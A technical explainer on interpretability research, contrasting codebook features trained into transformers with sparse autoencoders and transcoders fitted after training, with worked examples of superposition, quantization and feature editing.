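# Discrete codebooks built into neural networks for interpretation and steering, compared with sparse dictionaries fitted after training

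## Why the parts of a network are hard to read, and two ways to get readable ones

Discrete codebooks and sparse dictionaries are tools of interpretability research, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activation. In a large language model the list may contain thousands of numbers, and a person can usually learn very little from any one of them. Both tools rewrite the list as a few parts chosen from a long catalogue, in the hope that each part will mean something by itself. The network has to use a codebook's catalogue while it trains, whereas researchers fit a sparse dictionary's catalogue afterwards to the activations of a finished network, which they leave unchanged. Such a part is called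 a unit, the general term for anything inside a model that one might inspect and change individually.

### What a transformer does with a token

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts with a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Every layer then adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream.

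A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head takes in the residual stream at one token and adds a result to the stream at another. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. If r is the residual stream, a the combined output of the attention heads and m the output of the MLP block, then layer i computes

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

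and r₀ is the token's starting vector. After the last layer the model converts the total into a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model to lower its next-token loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed.

Neurons, in the strict sense, are inside the MLP block. The block expands its input into a longer list, typically four times as long as the residual stream, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and projects the result back down. The function is often ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the function acts on each entry separately, it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. This question makes little sense for a single entry of the residual stream, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting the surrounding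 weights to match would give a model that behaves identically.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Reading a network neuron by neuron mostly fails in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic.

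Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured this difficulty in *Sparse Transformer*. They had a language model describe a neuron from the texts that activate it most, then use only that description to guess which of 20 further texts activate it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Neurons from an ordinary small transformer scored 0.605 on average, while neurons from a model with the same next-token loss, but built so that only eight neurons per layer could be active at once, scored 0.866. An ordinary model with equally wide layers reached only 0.667, so width alone did not explain the gap.

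The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input, such as a colour or grammatical number. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition with three colours in two dimensions. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The activation is the sum of the directions of the colours present. We can check for a colour by multiplying the activation entry by entry with that colour's direction and adding up the products.

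| Colours present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Check for red | Check for green | Check for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron stands for a colour. Neuron 1 has the same value for green as for blue, so a person who watched it alone could not tell them apart. If negative results are set to zero, as ReLU does, the checks identify the right colours in the first four rows, though at half strength when two are present. They fail in the last row because all three colours together cancel out, giving the same activation as no colours. Red at one third of full strength also gives exactly the same activation as full red mixed with two thirds of green and two thirds of blue. These ambiguities disappear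 if at most two colours ever occur together.

That condition is sparsity. When few features are active at a time, they seldom interfere, so a network can benefit from storing many in superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so wider layers have room for many more features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that if a layer of d neurons holds n on-or-off features in suitably spread directions, this kind of check almost always finds which features are active, as long as their number is at most on the order of d/log n.

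In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether trained networks do this by training very small ones to fit five artificial features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carried over to real networks.

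Korznikov and colleagues tested a more realistic case, in which the features came from training on language rather than from the experimenters. They took one MLP block of their sparse model, with 8,192 neurons, and trained an ordinary block of 1,024 neurons to imitate it. Each neuron in the smaller block drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One neuron in the smaller block mixed body-part words, verbs following "they", and expressions of time. The model was still simpler than a commercial system, since it had five layers and was trained only on children's stories.

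### What a useful unit must allow

To improve on the neuron, a unit must have a meaning that a person can identify, and changing the unit must change the model's behaviour in the way the person would predict from that meaning.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a variable the model computes with, paired with a description a person can read. The variable must be part of the computation that produces the output, a condition the paper calls nativeness. Under the agreement condition, anyone who knows how much the variable contributes should be able to predict, before changing it, how far an output score will move, to within a stated tolerance. A further condition requires the description to be accurate, and it can fail while the others hold. For example, a variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about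 gender. Its numerical effect on the output may be perfectly predictable, but the label would still be misleading.

Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect some property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, trace some of the confusion between what is present and what is used to the word "feature". The literature uses it for a direction that a fitting method returns, for a component that later computation depends on, and for a property of the data, such as being a noun. Evidence that a returned direction matches a property of the data does not show that the model computes with that direction.

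*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) describes a two-step test for these two demands. A researcher first collects many texts in which the unit is active and guesses what it represents. If the texts cluster around "candle", "matches" and "lighters", the unit may have to do with fire. The researcher then switches the unit on while the model is writing and checks whether fire comes up in the text.

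### When the units are learned, and what a unit is

Researchers who want better units face two choices that discussions often run together.

One choice is when to learn the readable units. Built-in units form while the model is being trained or fine-tuned, and the model has to compute through them. Post-hoc units come from a separate fitting step on a frozen model, whose weights no longer change.

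The other choice is whether to treat features as points or as directions, a contrast Tamkin and colleagues draw. A point is a vector of fixed size that is either added or left out, so it carries a single bit. A direction has a strength that can take any value in a range.

Tamkin and colleagues argue for points on the grounds that strengths are hard to interpret. If a feature is active at 0.52, it is unclear whether the property is weakly present or the value reflects the model's uncertainty about it. A single direction can also have different meanings for positive and negative values. Mack and colleagues found this in their ParityTransformer, a model with built-in units that vary in strength and can take either sign. The positive and negative activations of one unit usually had unrelated meanings, so they counted each unit as two. Tamkin and colleagues also worry that a network could pass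 information through many small values that nobody inspects. This is less of a concern for methods that keep only the k largest values and set the rest to zero.

Discrete codes have their own problems, which Tamkin and colleagues list. Many properties, such as sentiment, come in degrees, and a network with on-or-off codes can express degrees only by combining several codes. The meaning might then lie in the combinations rather than in individual codes. A single code can also stand for more than one thing, and they found cases of this in their own models.

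The two choices are independent, and examples exist of every combination. Tamkin and colleagues' codebook features are built-in and discrete. They fine-tune a language model to replace an activation with the sum of the few codes most similar to it. The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues is built-in but graded, since the eight active neurons in each MLP block keep their strengths. Madsen and colleagues' Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, is also built-in and graded. It is a concept bottleneck, a design whose units are trained to match concepts named in advance, here from a library of more than 33,000.

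*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) takes the post-hoc approach, fitting a codebook to a frozen model's activations and assigning each token to its nearest code. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier method of this kind. The best-known post-hoc units are the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's activation as a weighted sum of a few directions.

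| | Discrete: a unit is on or off | Graded: a unit has a strength |
|---|---|---|
| **Built-in** | Codebook features (Tamkin and colleagues) | TopK-sparse transformers (Korznikov and colleagues); concept bottlenecks (Madsen and colleagues) |
| **Post-hoc** | Vector-quantized concept discovery (Yu and colleagues) | Sparse autoencoders |

Codebook features and SAEs differ in both timing and discreteness, so if one does better, either difference or both could be the reason. Few experiments hold one choice fixed. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the language model and fitted only the codebooks, performance was significantly worse, which suggests that a model needs to adapt before it can run on codes.

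Yu and colleagues fitted their discrete codes after the model was trained. To compare the codes with SAE features, they removed the direction of a code or feature from the activation behind a model's answer and measured how much the model's confidence changed. On a news-classification task the change was 0.444 for the codes and 0.338 for the SAE features, and the gap was wider on film reviews and toxic comments. The comparison somewhat favours the codes, because Yu and colleagues learned them on the task's own data but used a general-purpose SAE. They also kept only the SAE's strongest feature for each token, which discards most of what a graded description offers.

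### The case for each route

The argument for built-in units is that we know the model uses them. In the ParityTransformer, every MLP block receives its input only through the sparse units, so whatever the block acts on must appear among them. Mack and colleagues contrast this with SAEs, where the connection between the units and the model's computation is a hypothesis. The guarantee covers only the parts of the network that have the bottleneck, and attention heads in the same model still read from the unrestricted residual stream. Similarly, the language models that Tamkin and colleagues steer have codebooks only on their attention heads, so their MLP blocks can still add arbitrary vectors.

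Having a place in the computation doesn't give a unit a meaning either. In its account of codebook features, the Stanford AI Lab wrote that many codes in its larger model appear uninterpretable at a glance.

The larger objection, which Tamkin and colleagues concede, is that their method means "interpreting a new network rather than the original one", and often a slightly weaker one. A readable substitute may be of little help to somebody who has to explain a system already in use. It can also be expensive to train. Mack and colleagues estimate that theirs costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary transformer of similar ability.

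Post-hoc units, by contrast, describe the model people actually use, and nobody has to retrain it or accept worse output. But they may reflect the fitting procedure rather than the model. Madsen and colleagues point to findings that SAEs fitted from different random starting points produce different sets of features. Mack and colleagues cite the more troubling result that SAEs fitted to transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, get interpretability scores close to those of SAEs fitted to trained ones. A dictionary may pick up structure in the text itself, whether or not the network uses it. This does not show that SAE features are artefacts in general, but it means that a convincing description of a feature is weak evidence that the network uses it until somebody has changed the feature and checked the effect on the output.

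Both routes also need to improve on plain neurons, which require no extra training and leave no part of the activation unexplained. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons measured neurons at the wrong place, after the MLP block had projected them back down. When they measured neurons before that step and used a better method for ranking their influence, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to account almost completely for how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. That is as compact as the equivalent set of SAE features. The result concerns only how few neurons a narrow task needs, and each of the 200 may still respond to unrelated things in other texts. It still weakens one common reason for learning new units, the belief that a network's own neurons are too entangled to trace a behaviour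 through.

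## Training a network to pass its activity through a codebook

Codebook features build on vector quantization, which engineers first used to compress data. It replaces a vector with the most similar entry in a finite list, called the codebook. Each vector in the codebook is a code. If a sender and a receiver share a codebook of 512 codes, the sender only has to transmit a code's position in the list, which takes 9 bits because 2⁹ = 512.

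### Learning a codebook by gradient descent

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the standard way to learn a codebook inside a neural network. In its model, the VQ-VAE (vector-quantized variational autoencoder), an encoder network turns an image or a sound into a set of vectors. A codebook replaces each vector with the nearest code, and a decoder network rebuilds the input from the codes alone. For images of 128 by 128 pixels, the encoder produced a 32-by-32 grid of vectors, and the codebook had 512 codes. The codes needed about 43 times fewer bits than the pixels, yet the rebuilt images looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. With speech, the rebuilt recordings kept the words but changed the intonation, although the network's training included no text.

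Such a network is hard to train with gradient descent, which works out how the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly, then adjusts the numbers to reduce the loss. A slight change in the encoder's output usually leaves the same code nearest, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. The VQ-VAE avoids this problem with the straight-through estimator, which ignores the choice of code during the backward pass and copies the gradient at the decoder's input unchanged to the encoder's output.

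A one-dimensional example shows why the straight-through estimator can work. Suppose the codes are 0 and 1 and the encoder's output is 0.4, so the codebook passes on y = 0. Let the loss be (y − 1)². Its gradient at y = 0 is −2, so a larger y would reduce the loss. The encoder's true gradient is zero, but the straight-through estimator uses −2. With a step size of 0.1, the encoder's output rises to 0.6, the nearest code becomes 1, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.

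The same shortcut can also switch the encoder to a worse code. If the loss were (y − 0.3)², code 0 would already be the better choice, with a loss of 0.09 against 0.49 for code 1. But the gradient at y = 0 would be −0.6, so two steps would raise the encoder's output from 0.4 to 0.52 and switch it to code 1. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes straight-through gradients as biased but effective. The error comes from evaluating the gradient at the code rather than at the encoder's output, so *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) stresses keeping the two close together.

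The VQ-VAE's loss does this with two extra terms. If x is the input, z the encoder's output and e the nearest code, the network minimizes

L = −log p(x | e) + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

where sg, for stop-gradient, marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. The first term rewards the encoder and decoder for rebuilding the input. The second moves the code toward the encoder's output, and the third, the commitment loss, moves the encoder's output toward the code. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 made little difference. Because the copied gradient jumps over the codebook, the first term never reaches the codes. They learn only to resemble the vectors they replace.

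The post-hoc codebooks of Yu and colleagues use this layout of encoder, codebook and decoder to reconstruct a language model's activations.

### The codebook features method

Tamkin and colleagues start from a pretrained transformer and insert codebooks that by default have 10,000 codes each. For every token, each codebook does the following:

1. It applies layer norm to the activation, which shifts and rescales the numbers so that their average is zero and their spread is standard.
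2. It computes the cosine similarity between the activation a and every code c, which is a·c / (|a||c|). The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
3. It selects the k codes with the highest similarity.
4. It adds these codes together and passes on the sum instead of the activation.

For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4), there is no layer norm, and the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The activation has length 5, so its similarities to the codes are 3/5 = 0.6, 4/5 = 0.8 and −3/5 = −0.6. With k = 1, the codebook outputs (0, 1). With k = 2, it outputs (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1).

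Because cosine similarity depends only on direction, the codebook discards the activation's size, so (0.3, 0.4) and (30, 40) would give exactly the same outputs. With k = 2 it also discards the balance between the two codes, since (4, 3) and (3, 4) both become (1, 1). If k were 3, the third code would have to be (−1, 0), which points away from the activation, and the sum would go back to (0, 1). The number of active codes is always exactly k, whether or not the token needs that many. Tamkin and colleagues suggest letting k vary with the input as a possible improvement.

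They then fine-tune the whole model, codebooks included, on the loss

L = L_LM + λ · MSE(C(x), sg[x])

where L_LM is the usual next-token loss, x is the activation entering a codebook, C(x) is the sum that leaves it, and MSE is the mean squared difference between them. They set λ to 1. The second term is there because cosine similarity also ignores the length of a code. A code of (0, 100) would win the comparison just as often as (0, 1), so nothing in the selection step keeps codes from growing, and in practice they often grew until training became unstable. The stop-gradient lets this term move the codes but not the activations. Without it, the extra loss damaged the model's abilities.

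Unlike the codes in a VQ-VAE, the selected codes here receive gradients directly from the next-token loss, so they can move to wherever they help prediction most. With k = 1, the reconstruction term alone would draw each code toward the average of the activations that select it, but the next-token loss can move it away from that average if this helps the later layers. For each token, codes outside the top k get no gradient, which is one reason some codes never come into use. Despite the approximate gradients, Tamkin and colleagues trained networks of up to 24 layers with codebooks in every layer.

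### How much information a codebook can pass on

The output of a codebook depends only on which k codes it selects, and their order doesn't matter. With n codes there are

n! / (k! (n − k)!)

possible selections, a number written "n choose k". The codebook can therefore pass on at most log₂(n choose k) bits per token. For n = 10,000 and k = 8 there are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ selections, or 91 bits after rounding up.

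| What the rest of the network receives | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| 1 code out of 10,000 | 14 |
| 8 codes out of 10,000 | 91 |
| 100 codes out of 10,000 | 804 |
| 64 numbers of 16 bits (one attention head) | 1,024 |
| 1,024 numbers of 4 bits | 4,096 |
| 1,024 numbers of 16 bits | 16,384 |

On the FAR.AI website, Tamkin and colleagues describe the information in an activation as shrinking by a factor of more than 100. Their largest model has a width of 1,024 numbers, or 16,384 bits at 16 bits per number. Comparing that with the 91 bits from one codebook with k = 8 gives a factor of 180. But each attention layer in that model has 16 heads, and each head has its own codebook for its own 64 numbers. The fairer comparison for one codebook is 91 bits against 1,024, a factor of about 11. The ratio is the same for the whole layer, at 1,456 bits (16 × 91) against 16,384. An MLP block has a single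 codebook for all 1,024 numbers, and k = 100 gives a factor of about 20.

These limits are still tight, and the real flow of information is probably lower. A codebook reaches its full capacity only if it makes every possible selection equally often, but trained codebooks use a few codes very often and most codes rarely. The 1,024 bits of an ordinary head are also an upper limit, because they measure the storage its numbers take up, and later layers may not be able to use all of it.

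### Choosing the place and size of the codebooks

In an attention head, the codebook comes just before the head's result is projected into the residual stream. In an MLP block, it comes between the block's output and the stream. The stream itself does not pass through a codebook, because deep networks are hard to train without an uninterrupted path from layer to layer. If all the attention heads and MLP blocks have codebooks, everything the layers add to the stream comes from codes. But a later layer receives only the sum of the contributions from many codebooks.

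*CodeUnlearn* (2024), which uses codes to remove selected knowledge from a language model, argues against giving every attention head its own codebook. The layer's output then combines codes from all the heads and could again hold features in superposition. The paper instead places one codebook after both the attention layer and the residual connection, so that no information can bypass it. This codebook needs more than one active code, because using a single code lowered performance considerably.

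Raising k, the number of codes active at once, lets a codebook carry more information but makes its activity harder to read. With 8 active codes out of 10,000, doubling the size of the codebook adds 8 bits of capacity, while allowing a ninth active code adds about 10. Larger codebooks also take more memory. In the 410-million-parameter model, giving each of the 384 attention heads 10,000 codes of 64 numbers adds about 246 million parameters. The limit of k = 8 applies to each codebook separately, so 3,072 codes are active for every token across 24 layers of 16 heads, and a full account of one prediction would be long.

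This model predicted text less well with codebooks on its MLP blocks than with codebooks on its attention heads, even with k = 100. Lower capacity may partly explain this, since 100 codes from one codebook carry 804 bits, while the 16 attention codebooks together carry 1,456. Raising k for the MLP blocks brought diminishing returns. Tamkin and colleagues got better results with grouped codebooks, which split the activation into 16 equal pieces and give each piece its own smaller codebook. The idea comes from product quantization, a compression method in which the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of stored vectors. For example, two codebooks of 100 codes store 200 vectors but can represent 10,000 combinations. Making the codes in the grouped model learn ten times faster than the rest of the network made training more stable and raised accuracy by 4–5%.

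However, the grouped model used k = 64 in each of its 16 groups, so it had 1,024 active codes per MLP block, as many as there were numbers in the original activation. Each code also describes only one sixteenth of the vector, so a property that the network spreads over the whole vector would be represented by a combination of codes from different groups rather than by a single code.

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which builds on codebook features, points out that these arrangements substantially change the transformer's architecture, which makes the model slower and less compatible with existing software.

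### Three test beds

Tamkin and colleagues tried the method on one artificial dataset and two collections of English text. They knew what the network had to represent only for the artificial dataset.

The artificial dataset, TokFSM, comes from a finite state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by fixed rules. This one has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state leads to 10 others, picked at random when the machine was set up, and the machine moves to each with equal probability. A run through states 18, 00 and 39 becomes the digits 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9, and the network reads and predicts one digit at a time. To predict well, it has to join two digits into a state, work out which states can follow, and turn the answer back into digits. Because the moves are random, even the ordinary network gets only 46% of digits right, so the researchers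 also count how often the network generates moves that the machine allows.

This makes it possible to check the codes against known answers. A network could usefully track the 100 states, and also each state paired with the first digit of the next one. There are 686 such pairs rather than 1,000, because several of a state's successors often start with the same digit. Each MLP block outputs only 128 numbers, so it can't give every pair its own number. If the codes separate the pairs anyway, they have undone some superposition. Tamkin and colleagues analyse the most restrictive version, with k = 1 on every attention head and MLP block.

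| | TokFSM | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Runs of a 100-state machine, written in digits | Children's stories written by a language model | Wikipedia articles |
| Model | 4 layers, 4 heads per layer | 1 layer, 21 million parameters | 24 layers, 16 heads per layer, 410 million parameters |
| Codebooks in the main version | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Attention heads | Attention heads |
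| k in the main version | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Training steps | 20,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

The researchers use the two English models to test whether the method works on ordinary language. The TinyStories model has a single layer and covers a narrow range of subjects, while the WikiText-103 model is a version of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. In both, the researchers steer the topic of the output by switching codes on. In the version of the paper published at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Tamkin and colleagues also steer the gender of pronouns. Both models were small even by 2023 standards, and success on the state machine may not carry over to them, since a state is either present or absent and so suits an on-or-off code unusually well.

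### Points against directions

A single direction can carry more than the two meanings, one positive and one negative, described earlier. In an example from Tamkin and colleagues, a feature has strength x and a later layer computes

softmax(x, 2x − 1, 5x − 7)

where softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities and gives the largest number the highest one. The first entry is largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2. The network could thus use weak, medium and strong activations of one direction for three unrelated purposes. Someone who labelled the direction from its strongest activations would find only the third. A code has no strength in which to hide such distinctions.

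Tamkin and colleagues also answer some of the objections to points. They note that a network can express degrees of a property by combining codes or by having separate codes for different levels. They also address the worry that meaning could lie in complicated combinations of codes, arguing that selection by cosine similarity is too simple to allow much complexity. This argument is only partly convincing, because the earlier layers produce the activation, and training can move it close to whatever set of codes the later layers need. Larger codebooks might help with codes that stand for several things, but Tamkin and colleagues consider it unclear whether they would solve the problem.

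None of their experiments changes only the discreteness of the units. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) makes that comparison for units fitted after training. It mainly uses transcoders, small networks that learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input through a few active features. In the binary version, every active feature has a strength of exactly 1. The binary and continuous versions were otherwise nearly identical, and both were fitted to the same frozen language model of 135 million parameters. The comparison doesn't test codebook features themselves, which also choose units by cosine similarity and use the same vectors to rebuild the activation.

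The graded version showed the problem that Tamkin and colleagues describe. One feature responded to documentation inside Python code when it was strongly active, but to all sorts of text when it was weakly active. Quirke and colleagues scored the features much as Korznikov and colleagues scored neurons, by how well a language model's explanation of each one predicted where it was active. The average binary feature scored at least as well as the average graded one at every layer and every k they tried. One binary feature, for the verb "search", got a perfect score.

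That average does not account for how often each feature was active, though. The binary transcoder had more features that were active extremely often, including one with no discernible meaning that was active on over half of all tokens. No graded feature was active on more than 10% of them. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they were active, the graded version scored slightly higher. Replacing the MLP block with a binary transcoder also harmed the model's predictions more than a graded one did. Quirke and colleagues suggest that information from the weak activations had moved into the very frequent features, so the uninterpretable information was still there after graded strengths were removed.

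If that is right, a high average interpretability score for codes is weak evidence that the model as a whole is interpretable, because a few uninterpretable codes might account for much of its computation. A model that trains with its codebooks may adapt in ways a frozen one cannot, so the binary transcoder results don't establish whether built-in codes have the same problem. Still, the TinyStories model also had a few codes that were active extremely often, and the problem would be most likely to appear in those.

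### Larger models with codebooks

Codebooks have since appeared in much larger language models, mostly as a way to improve prediction. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models of 70 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict both the next token and a summary of the next few tokens. They averaged the activations of four consecutive tokens, split the average into pieces, and fit a codebook of 64 codes to each piece. An extra module predicted the next average in terms of these codes, and the model added this prediction to its token activations. They also added the module to an existing Llama model of 8 billion parameters and continued its training.

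*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) scales this design up to 8.9 billion parameters and 5.73 trillion tokens of text. Its 32 codebooks have 128 codes each, which allows 128³² = 2²²⁴ combinations. The model reached the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, the ordinary transformer it is based on, after 51.3% of the training tokens. Part of the gain came from its greater size, because in shorter runs an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters did about as well but needed more computation.

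These models have codebooks but no discrete bottleneck. For each codebook, the extra module assigns weights to all 128 codes and passes on their weighted average instead of selecting one code. Since each code is a list of 128 numbers, this average can vary continuously in up to 127 independent ways. The model then adds the result to token activations that never went through a codebook. Van den Oord and colleagues had already tried training with weighted mixtures in 2017, gradually hardening them into single codes, but the decoder always learned to undo the mixing and no quantization took place.

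The codebooks in the larger model affect what it writes, so the model can be adjusted by updating a small number of parameters. The Intern-NCP Team continued training on programming examples but updated only the codebooks and the parts that predict codes, 17 million parameters in all. The average score on programming tests rose from 30.0 to 32.7.

Some work on latent reasoning, in which a model carries out intermediate steps as vectors instead of words, also represents each vector with a single code. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) render written solutions to mathematics problems as images, have a vision network compress each image into a short series of vectors, and replace every vector with its nearest code. A decoder learns to recover the written solution from the codes. They then add the codes to the language model's vocabulary and train the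 model to produce a series of them, in the same way as words, before giving its answer. The series can be up to 20 times shorter than the written reasoning. They tested the method on Qwen3-VL and LLaMA-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Here the bottleneck lies between reasoning steps, while the layers that compute each step remain continuous. To interpret the codes, people use the decoder to translate the whole series back into text, rather than working out what each code responds to. Chang and colleagues encourage useful translations by rewarding the model when a separate, frozen language model can reach the right answer from the decoded text. The frozen model's success shows that the text contains enough to solve the problem, but the trained model might still use the codes in some other way to reach its own answer.

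## Fitting a dictionary to a network that is already trained

To fit a dictionary to a trained model, researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record its activations at one place, and train a separate, small network to rebuild each activation from a few parts. This small network is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE's encoder turns an activation x, a list of n numbers, into a much longer list f of feature strengths, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

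f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Unlike a codebook, an SAE uses one set of vectors to select features and another to rebuild the activation.

The function σ and the training loss together make the strengths sparse. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the main versions. Early SAEs used ReLU and penalized the sum of the strengths:

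L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

This penalty also weakens the features that should be active. Suppose an activation lies exactly along one feature of length 1, with strength a. The SAE then minimizes (a − f)² + λf, where f is the strength it assigns to the feature. The best value is f = a − λ/2, which is always too small. The directions also need a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by halving a feature's strength and doubling its length.

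A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets strengths below the threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Its loss penalizes the number of active features, written ‖f‖₀, instead of their strengths:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

This lets the number of active features vary from token to token. The thresholds have the same zero-gradient problem as the choice of a code, which McDougall and colleagues also solve with straight-through estimators.

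This worked example uses the activation x = (3, 1, 2), a dictionary of four features, and k = 2. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, with no offsets.

| Feature | Direction | Strength before selection | Strength after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| B | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| C | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| D | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.4 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.32, 1.76). The reconstruction error is what remains:

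e = x − x̂ = (0, −0.32, 0.24)

A JumpReLU SAE with every threshold at 1.5 would give the same result. The error equals −0.4 times feature D, and its squared length is only about 1% of the activation's. Feature D cannot correct this error because strengths cannot be negative, so the dictionary would need another feature pointing the opposite way.

### Adding the error back

When researchers change a feature while the model runs, they usually add the error back afterwards. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the steps. They compute e, change the strength of feature i from fᵢ to a chosen value α, run the decoder on the edited strengths, and add e to the result. If dᵢ is the feature's direction, the model receives

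x + (α − fᵢ) dᵢ

In the example, switching off feature B gives (3, 1, 2) − 2.2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, −0.32, 0.24). If nobody changes a strength, the model receives exactly x and behaves as before, so any change in the output must come from the edit and not from a poor reconstruction.

The drawback is that the model can still use everything the dictionary missed, whereas a codebook inside the network leaves no such remainder. If some of the information about sport is in the dictionary's error e, switching off every feature labelled "sport" will leave it there. The model's unchanged behaviour is also no evidence of the dictionary's quality, since adding the error back would leave the model unaffected even if the dictionary's directions were random.

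McDougall and colleagues measured how much the model's next-token loss rose when they left out the part of the activation that the SAE missed. The size of that part was a poor guide to the rise in loss. SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on the outputs of attention heads or MLP blocks, although they missed a roughly similar fraction of the activation's variance. A likely reason is that an error in the stream affects the whole running total, while an error elsewhere affects only one layer's contribution.

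McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned some of their dictionaries on a second loss, which compares the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. This pushes the features to preserve what later layers use, much as the next-token loss does for Tamkin and colleagues' codes, but here only the dictionary is trained. Wider SAEs find some features that narrower ones miss entirely. McDougall and colleagues' list of open problems includes how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

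### Transcoders

An SAE fitted to an MLP block's output describes what the block produced, but not how the block got there from its input. A transcoder predicts the output from the input:

ŷ = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖²

Here x is the block's input, and σ or an added penalty again keeps the strengths sparse. A feature's encoder vector describes the input pattern that activates it, and its decoder vector describes what the feature adds to the residual stream.

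This makes it easier to trace computation from layer to layer. Suppose a feature in an early layer has strength f and decoder vector d, and a feature in a later layer has encoder vector w. The early feature directly adds f × (w·d) to the later one's input. This formula holds only if the attention patterns and the rescaling before each block stay fixed. Korznikov and colleagues also found that transcoders recovered the known neurons of their sparse model more closely than SAEs did.

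McDougall and colleagues trained two extensions. A skip transcoder adds a term W_skip x to the prediction, so that the features do not have to describe the linear part of the block's behaviour. This lowers the error, but the extra matrix is dense and has no readable features. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the outputs of many MLP blocks together, because a network may spread one feature over several layers. Its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, and McDougall and colleagues trained it only for their two smallest models (270 million and 1 billion parameters). On an example prompt, it needed fewer features than separate transcoders to account for the same share of the influence on the model's prediction.

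A transcoder also leaves an error, the difference between MLP(x) and ŷ. Adding this error back restores the model's behaviour, but computing it requires running the original MLP, so the transcoder has not fully replaced the block it is meant to explain.

### The dictionaries now available

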